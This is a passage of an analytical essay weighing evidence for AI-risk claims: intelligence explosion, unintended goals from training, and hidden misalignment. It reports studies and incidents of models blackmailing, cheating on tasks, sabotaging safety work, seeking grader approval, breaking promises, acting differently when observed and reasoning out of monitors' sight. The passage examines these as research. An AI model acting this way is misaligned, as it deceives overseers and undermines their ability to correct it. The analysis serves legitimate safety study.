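Thorstad also objects that research speeds up only as much as its slowest parts allow. If programming takes half a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the research as a whole only doubles in speed. Two slow parts seem particularly important. Training a new AI system takes months, and testing an algorithm often requires an expensive experiment.

Eth and Davidson considered whether training and experiments could limit how fast AI speeds up its own improvement. In a summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they say that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. If that continues, the bottleneck would shrink as the software improves.

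A version of Cotra's assumption shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose that the speed of research is the square root of the product of labour and experiments, and that the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If they can also run twice as many useful experiments, research goes twice as fast, and an explosion still requires r above 1. But if the number of useful experiments stays the same, research goes only about 1.4 times as fast, and an explosion requires r above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research would then take 1.32 times as long as the last, and progress would slow. Two people who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether to expect an explosion, if they disagree about whether more efficient software allows more useful experiments.

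The simple growth model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Human teams don't work like this, because people duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an explosion need an extra parameter for how well technology lets people do work in parallel. If its value is low, an explosion would need a higher r.

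Davidson thinks METR's results rule out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, because the pace of progress doubled while the growth of computing power did not speed up. The results don't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he has always found more plausible. He concludes that an explosion "could go either way". His argument against the extreme view is good if AI caused most of the doubling, but if better reinforcement learning caused it, as nostalgebraist suggests, we have learned much less about bottlenecks.

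### Verdict on claim 1

Claim 1 meets the testability criterion, but some parts of it have faced much harder tests than others. Progress could have stalled after 2023, but it sped up. The claim that AI contributes substantially to AI research also has good support, though estimates of how much it contributes still depend heavily on one company's partly secret data.

Nobody has yet tested the claim of a runaway. It depends on whether r is high enough to overcome diminishing returns and bottlenecks, which can be measured, but current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does and how companies divide their computing power. Outsiders could use these data and the results of Davidson's retraining test to estimate r much more accurately. Doing this in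 time may be getting harder, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Even a good estimate of r wouldn't show how far an explosion would go, because r could fall below the threshold soon after AI overtakes people. The prediction that AI will end up far beyond human level is therefore still an extrapolation. But a low r wouldn't refute claim 1. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and AI could then overtake people at a steadier pace. A long stall in progress despite growing effort would count against claim 1, but only if its proponents say roughly when they expect AI to overtake people.

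## Testability: whether training produces unintended goals

Claim 4, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, supports much of the case for catastrophe. Power-seeking machines are alarming mainly if they have goals people would not have chosen. Developers train new models all the time, so researchers can test this claim now. But they can observe only how a model behaves, and models with different goals may behave alike in most situations.

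### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for claim 4 mainly by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet people want sugar, fat and sex rather than as many descendants as possible. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small mismatch "turned into a big difference" once people could make Oreos. He expects the same with AI, so he thinks a model's helpfulness today probably won't last.

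The book's online supplement grants that companies can train a model to act kindly. According to *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, the kindness is a balance between many internal mechanisms, and what matters is what those mechanisms would pursue in a superintelligence. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The second claim follows from the first only if safe preferences are very rare among those that training might produce. Showing that they are rare raises the same problem of counting goals as the theorem about power.

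Barnett and colleagues reply that training gives developers much finer control than evolution had. Gradient descent, the training procedure, directly adjusts every number inside a model, whereas natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Selecting genomes is therefore more like adjusting a program that trains models than like training a model. They think upbringing is a closer parallel to training. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

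The difference is real, but controlling every number does not give developers control over goals. Gradient descent changes the numbers to raise a score, and that score does not favor the intended goal over another that earns just as much. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known example. Designers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. If the designers had moved the coin around, the two goals would have earned different scores, but developers can make such changes only for the differences they think of.

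Other critics point out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that a language model, by contrast, encounters human values throughout its training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that models need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, because developers begin by training them on vast amounts of human writing. The intended goal is therefore available to the model, which is an important advantage over evolution, but the model may not adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept among those it has.

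*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. That seems closer to what developers do, since they inspect their models and choose what to encourage. But Darwin remarked that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal unintentionally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) quote him at the start of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, their study of how this happens in language models. So the analogies give us several hypotheses about training, and we need evidence from training itself to choose between them.

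### Six cases and three theories

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real models. The supplement's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six cases:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that spread by themselves) and left itself messages.
2. Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in Anthropic's hypothetical scenario.
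3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
4. The chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They focus on such edge cases because an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary use. They think the list is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that it contradicts the theory that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour looks human. That reply fits every item on the list, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that the behaviour is rare.

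The six cases count against the theory that making AIs nice is easy. If it were, we would expect few such failures from companies that were trying to prevent them. The cases do much less to show whether AIs have alien drives or human ones. If anything, they favor human drives, since a truly alien drive could take almost any form, and it would be a strange coincidence if all six cases looked so familiar. Human drives aren't very reassuring, though. Barnett and colleagues argue that people who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans, but a blackmailer with superhuman abilities would be dangerous whether it was a human or an AI.

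What each side predicted also matters. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, claims that models are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button rather than what is good for them, "just as theory has predicted for decades". This claim deserves some credit, because warnings that machines would exploit a flawed measure of success are much older than language models. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and this objection deserves credit too.

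The critics' slogan, "You do get what you train for", is also a weak prediction until someone defines "what you train for". It could mean what the score rewards or what the developers intended. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, a critic could say that training had produced what it rewarded, and Yudkowsky could say of the same event that training had failed to produce what Anthropic wanted.

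### What chimpanzees have to do with it

A list of six striking cases is also weak evidence because somebody picked them out of an enormous number of conversations. Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made the best-known criticism of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

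Ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have named the water and the bird separately. A collection of such anecdotes can't settle which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of the signs were prompted imitations of Nim's teachers.

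Summerfield and colleagues found the same weaknesses in research on AI. Researchers relied on a few remarkable transcripts and often had no control condition to show what a model does when the supposed motive is missing. They described outputs in mental language, such as "wants" or "pretends", which assumes the conclusion. They also lacked a clear theory of what scheming is and when to expect it. The criticisms give us a reasonable standard for the experiments, though they don't show that models don't scheme. Several of the experiments meet that standard better than the six cases do.

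### Bad behaviour that spreads, and good behaviour that does

One of the most surprising experiments had good controls from the start. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, as did one trained on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class.

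MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something similar under more realistic conditions. They studied reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

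Neither experiment rewarded sabotage or talk of enslaving humans, so both are good evidence that training can have effects nobody intended. They are poor evidence for alien drives, because the same code or the same cheating had very different effects depending on whether a person would consider it wrong in context. That difference is easy to understand if a model learns from human writing what sort of character cheats and then behaves like that character, but it is hard to explain with an alien drive.

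If bad behaviour spreads this way, good behaviour might too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) by training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but didn't help in separate audits, so it was the more general lesson that carried over. However, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often carries over poorly.

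*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. The trained version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, improved in subjects left out of training and was harder to push into playing a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models. The researchers suspect their training data weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

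Optimists also have evidence that some misbehaviour comes from unclear instructions. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader could make an illegal insider trade. The rate of illegal trading fell to nearly 0 per cent when the standing instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. *Alignment will happen by default* concludes that the model had been trying to guess which balance of helpfulness and harmlessness people wanted. That is plausible, and it is good news for any situation that developers foresee, but in unforeseen situations the model would have only its guess to rely on.

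Training does not reliably produce even reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being instructed to. But the research group EleutherAI had more trouble producing reward hacking than it expected. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS family does so much more readily. Similar training affects different models so differently that a general law about whether it produces reward hacking is not much use.

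### Learning to please the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one that tries to score well, as long as the scoring rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI, found a way to tell such models apart. They call any process that scores a model's output a grader. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

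To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward a programming construction called a list comprehension and users who prefer a for-loop, which does the same job. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards them) − (rate if the grader rewards loops).

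If the documents merely drew attention to comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. If the model put its users first, the gap would be negative.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users, developers or a fictional EU regulation against one another, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everybody.

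They then tried something more serious than programming style. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these were reversed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates of broken promises:

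| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The rates are harder to interpret than the gap. Both sets of documents made the early model much more honest than before, probably because they contained so much about promises. Before this extra training, the late model broke its promise nearly as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

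This study answers most of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*. It uses matched comparisons, a measurable definition, and about 300 attempts for each rate. It labels its striking transcripts as cherry-picked. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have learned cheating less thoroughly, changed far less.

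The result may not generalize. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they aren't the models that people use, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3 while taking a course, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The failure to replicate counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two developers trained their models differently.

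### Predicting what training will do

Most of these experiments found effects that nobody had predicted in detail. Several groups now want to calculate in advance which behaviours training will spread. They use mathematics from evolutionary biology, so Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution has proved useful, though perhaps not for the purpose they intended.

Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, with which biologists work out how far selection shifts a population's average for some trait, such as tail length:

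ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

T is the average level of some trait in a model's answers, such as flattery, and ΔT is its change after one training update. The score s measures how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The last term covers changes in an answer's score. It is zero for a trait like flattery, because how flattering an answer is doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it.

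Suppose 20 per cent of answers are flattering, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20 to 24 per cent. This can happen even if the score doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to have some other feature that it does reward.

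They tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the researchers rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. In different versions of the training, the suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control version had no suggestions. Afterwards they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

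Soubki and colleagues rewarded correct arithmetic and got a model that adopts the answers people suggest. This is a small-scale example of claim 4. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, and following it is presumably easier for a small model to learn than multiplication. Anyone who looked at the training questions could have seen the risk.

The Price equation follows from its definitions and describes a change that has already happened, since calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. To predict a change, researchers also need a theory of which answers training will favour.

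Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for such theories called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could win even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided training was varied enough.

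As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in up to 1,000 rounds. If the same rounds are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to 10. The strategy "work out what the grader wants and do that" can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds either way, so variety favours it over the narrow tricks. But "do what the developers intend" also works on every kind of task if the grading is accurate, so the example doesn't show which general strategy will win.

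This prediction is useful because it contradicts a sensible rival view, that more varied training should make models safer. Developers ordinarily respond to a wrong goal by varying the training so that the goal stops earning a good score, as moving the coin would have done. Højmark and colleagues expect this remedy to fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well however varied the tasks are. Researchers could train some models on a few kinds of task and others on many, using equal computing power, then compare their grader gaps. The two sides expect opposite results, and the test doesn't require a superintelligence.

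Another method has produced forecasts that researchers could check. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to predict the effects of reinforcement learning using only measurements from the end of that earlier stage. The method combines how common a behaviour already is with how much better it scores than its alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation with the actual improvements was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation. The method also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

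How common a behaviour becomes in training depends heavily on how common it was at the start. Suppose a behaviour's odds rise by 10 per cent with each update. After 100 updates, the odds are about 13,800 times as high. A behaviour that began in 1 answer out of 1,000 now appears in about 93 per cent of answers, while one that began in 1 out of 10 million appears in about 0.14 per cent. If real training works roughly like this, developers can look for rare misbehaviour before reinforcement learning and work out which kinds are likely to become common.

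These forecasts count against the claim that the results of training are practically impossible to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that their claim is about the preferences of a mature AI, not next month's scores. But then they can't use unpredictability at today's scale as evidence for it.

Researchers have done less to answer the remaining complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*, about mental language. Even Højmark and colleagues refer to what a model "believes", though they tie the word to a measurable difference in behaviour. Jan Betley, who led the work on emergent misalignment, now argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) that this vocabulary probably holds alignment science back. He would rather describe computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. This would suit the new theories, which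 concern traits and how often they occur, and don't depend on whether a model wants anything.

### Sometimes unintended, or almost never safe?

The modest version of claim 4, that training sometimes produces behaviour its developers did not intend, easily meets the testability criterion. It could have been wrong, for example if cheating on programming tasks had never affected a model's other behaviour, but controlled experiments at several organisations have supported it. These results contradict the rival view that models simply do what developers want, which few people who work on training still hold without qualification.

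Yudkowsky and Soares need the far stronger claim that training almost never produces safe goals in a superintelligence. The experiments give this claim much less support. Researchers have made models behave better as well as worse, the worst results came from training that rewarded bad conduct or made cheating possible, and the failures have mostly resembled human behavior or pursued the score used in training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent, but the worry about later models has to rest on something other than how badly current models behave.

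Supporters of the strong version can discount the good behaviour. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from the book's supplement, argues that a Claude model's resistance to being made harmful is weak evidence that it cares about harmlessness, since many brittle substitutes for that goal would produce the same resistance. This is correct, but by the same reasoning, blackmail in a test is weak evidence of an alien goal, because many harmless quirks of a model trained on fiction would produce it too. If supporters count the bad behaviour as evidence and discount the good, no behaviour can count against their theory.

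Carlsmith's argument needs only the intermediate claim that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He gave this a probability of 40 per cent, and these experiments do not make that figure unreasonable. Apollo Research treats the matter as open. Two of its central questions in *Apollo Update May 2026* are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. It has moved its main effort from testing current models to studying how training shapes them, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

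## Falsifiability: hidden misalignment and the single chance

Of the six claims, claim 5, that misalignment may stay hidden until it is too late to correct, is the hardest to reconcile with Overton's falsifiability criterion. If it is right, even years of good behaviour are weak evidence that a system is safe. The claim then seems to fit whatever happens, because bad behaviour would confirm that training goes wrong, and a misaligned system waiting for its chance would behave well anyway.

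### The coworker's cookies

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares defend part of the argument. They write that if developers train a chatbot over and over until it says that it is friendly and wants to help, its saying so is "just not very much evidence about its internal state". They add that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would have bad results if the AI pursued them in earnest.

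Barnett and colleagues reply that this argument would work against anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everybody. Many goals could lead someone to share food, and arguably most of them aren't generous. We still eat the cookies, because nothing specific suggests a plot. For the same reason, they find it implausible that AIs are secretly planning to kill us. They object that a theory which predicts nothing about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", but they don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof.

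The cookie example shows that a long list of conceivable motives is no reason for suspicion. But we trust the coworker mainly because of what we know about coworkers. People have eaten an enormous number of office cookies, and hardly anyone has died from them. We have no such record for AI systems that could take over, because no such system has existed. Developers have also found unintended motives in trained models, such as o3's growing tendency to please its grader, though that is far from a plan to kill everyone. Before any further evidence, hidden misalignment is therefore more likely than poisoned cookies, but nobody knows by how much.

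Yudkowsky and Soares are right that what a chatbot says about itself is weak evidence of its goals. Training makes a model almost certain to say "I'm here to help" whatever its goals are, just as nearly every job applicant claims to work hard. Good conduct in situations that training didn't cover is better evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs in such situations every day, often give them new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a misaligned system would reveal its misalignment.

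### What good behaviour is worth

Suppose that a safe system behaves well on any given occasion with probability 0.999. A misaligned system that is trying to hide manages it with probability 0.99, because it occasionally slips. If we begin with a 50 per cent suspicion that a system is misaligned, then after seeing it behave well once, our suspicion should be

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 49.8%.

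One day of good behavior is only weak evidence that a system is safe, but many such days are stronger evidence. The table also covers a system that hides its misalignment perfectly and so behaves exactly as a safe one would.

| What we observe | Suspicion if a misaligned system sometimes slips | Suspicion if it hides perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour once | 49.8% | 50% |
| Good behaviour on 100 independent occasions | 29% | 50% |
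| Good behaviour on 1,000 independent occasions | 0.01% | 50% |
| Bad behaviour once | 91% | 50% |

Believers may treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, since a single failure raises our suspicion by 41 percentage points and a single success lowers it by only 0.2. But they can't count the failures and give the successes no weight. Before we look, the chance of seeing good behaviour is 99.45 per cent and the chance of seeing bad behaviour is 0.55 per cent. The average of the two resulting suspicions, weighted by those chances, must equal the 50 per cent we started with, so if bad behaviour would raise our suspicion, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly.

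A million conversations in which copies of one model receive similar requests may provide little more evidence about hidden misalignment than a few, because the copies tend to behave alike. The expectation that millions of conversations a day would have removed the suspicion by now assumes that the conversations are independent.

A misaligned system might also hide perfectly. Suppose our 50 per cent suspicion is split evenly between this possibility and a system that sometimes slips. Enough good behaviour rules out the system that slips, which leaves 25 points of suspicion against 50 for a safe system, or 33 per cent. No further good behaviour will reduce it. Someone who initially gave perfect hiding only 1 of the 50 points will end up at about 2 per cent. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely perfect hiding is, and good behaviour can't settle that.

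To hide misalignment perfectly, a system would have to recognise every test and consistently act aligned, and it would have to start before it had become very good at either. Researchers have found that models sometimes act differently when they appear to be observed, which is some evidence that they can tell when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a system as inconsistent as Sonnet 4 was in Hägele and colleagues' experiments would probably reveal some sign of misalignment over millions of conversations, though more capable systems may be better at hiding it.

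### "Some system will" and "no system will"

Part of the dispute comes from the logical form of the two sides' claims. In Popper's example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can refute "there is a swan that isn't white". The claim that some AI system will hide its misalignment until it is too late resembles the second statement, because however many systems turn out to be safe, the next one might not be. "No AI system will ever do this" is falsifiable, because a single case would refute it. Some sceptics conclude that theirs is the scientific view and that we should accept it until somebody proves otherwise.

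The mathematician Olle Häggström calls people who argue like this "vulgopopperians". His example concerned claim 1. Two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, doubted that people could build superintelligence within about a century, and dismissed arguments that they could as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagined an equally stubborn opponent who says that if superintelligence is out of reach, something must be in the way, and that we should assume superintelligence is coming until somebody identifies the obstacle. He considers both demands arbitrary and thinks people should weigh the evidence for each hypothesis rather than treat either as the default.

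Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this was unlikely, and that nobody had published anything comparable about AI. His reply seems right to me as a matter of method, whatever one thinks of the risk, because Dubhashi wanted the physicists' conclusion without making a comparable argument for it.

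Häggström's criticism applies to claim 5 as well. Falsifiability is useful because people can learn from a refutation, so it helps nobody if only a successful takeover could refute the claim that "no system will ever do this".

A claim that AI models have hidden goals is easier to test if it gives a rate. Suppose someone predicts that one in five of the leading models has a hidden goal. If auditors always find such goals, the probability of 20 clean audits in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence against the prediction. If auditors find only half of them, the probability is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, and the same result would be much weaker evidence.

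### Two theories that agree about the present

Kokotajlo responds to the charge that MIRI's theories of doom are unfalsifiable by arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict the same observations until it is too late, nothing we see before then can favour either, so they are equally unfalsifiable. Critics who reject the theory of doom for this reason could reject their own theory too. Kokotajlo considers this bad luck for us, but doesn't think it makes either theory less plausible.

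He illustrates the point with a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog is making testable predictions against anyone who expects the fire to go out, but not against a person who agrees that the room will get hotter and thinks the dog will somehow survive. Similarly, the prediction that general AI was coming was a real test against the many people who doubted it, but it doesn't distinguish believers in existential risk from sceptics who expected powerful AI and think it will be safe.

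This doesn't fully answer an earlier complaint by Matthew Barnett of Mechanize. He wrote that anyone whose model of the world supports sweeping claims with high confidence should be able to use it to make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth, for example, can tell us where to point a telescope next month.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about 1 in 10^18. However, physicists know the half-life because they have observed a great many such atoms. Similarly, Barnett says that chemists can predict how a reaction will end because they have strong evidence that reactions settle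 into an equilibrium, and that he has seen no comparable argument about AI.

Kokotajlo is right that a prediction both sides share can't count against only one of them. But Barnett is right about confidence. If two theories have made the same predictions so far, observations can't have given anyone a reason to prefer one, so a person who is nearly certain of catastrophe must have other grounds. The obvious grounds are claims 3 and 4, which do make predictions about present systems, but the evidence for their strong forms is too weak to support near certainty. Someone who is nearly certain of safety has the same problem.

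Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree less than their argument suggests. Kokotajlo criticizes MIRI for making fewer specific predictions than some other people who worry about AI, though he still rates it above the average commentator. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts for the next several years. Barnett's complaint is therefore about how MIRI argues, and it doesn't apply to everyone who believes there is a serious risk of catastrophe.

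### Looking inside the model

A laboratory could test the cookies for poison without asking what the coworker intended. The equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Two programs that would respond differently to the same future situation must already differ internally, so even a system that hides its misalignment perfectly must differ from a safe one. The problem is to find and recognise that difference.

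Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe progress on the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in a text. If someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, a good lens might show "Norway" before the model writes "krone". Some positions add mostly noise to the average, so the new version sorts the model's internal activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed such intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result as informal and preliminary.

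Finding a concept such as "Norway" in a model's internal activity is still a long way from finding a plan such as "wait until they can't stop me". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

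Developers can look for hidden misalignment by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but Lindsey worries that this will catch less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore soon have to rely more on other methods.

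Suppose a future tool raises an alarm for 60 per cent of misaligned systems and 5 per cent of safe ones. If we initially put the chance that a system is misaligned at 50 per cent, one reading without an alarm would lower it to 30 per cent, about as far as 100 independent occasions of good behaviour did in the table. An alarm would raise it to 92 per cent. If the tool works equally well on systems that hide their misalignment perfectly, a reading without an alarm would also reduce our suspicion that the system is one of these, which good behaviour can't do.

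Researchers could estimate a detection tool's error rates by training models to have hidden goals and asking other researchers to find them with the tool. But a tool that finds planted goals might miss goals that arose by themselves. Its error rates are an auxiliary assumption and, like any other, need independent support.

### "This model is safe" faces the same test

AI companies also make claims about hidden misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. "Pervasive" excludes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company supports the claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment.

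This claim is about something nobody has seen, so its proponents have to answer the question that critics put to Yudkowsky and Soares: what would have looked different if the claim were false? Earlier models' good behaviour supports it only if misaligned models would probably have behaved worse. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in its list of limitations, which includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes, that they have stronger hidden abilities, and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

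Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

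That last doubt matters most here. Suppose the methods return "low risk" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 per cent when it is high. That result would lower the estimated probability of high risk only from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may weaken the results.

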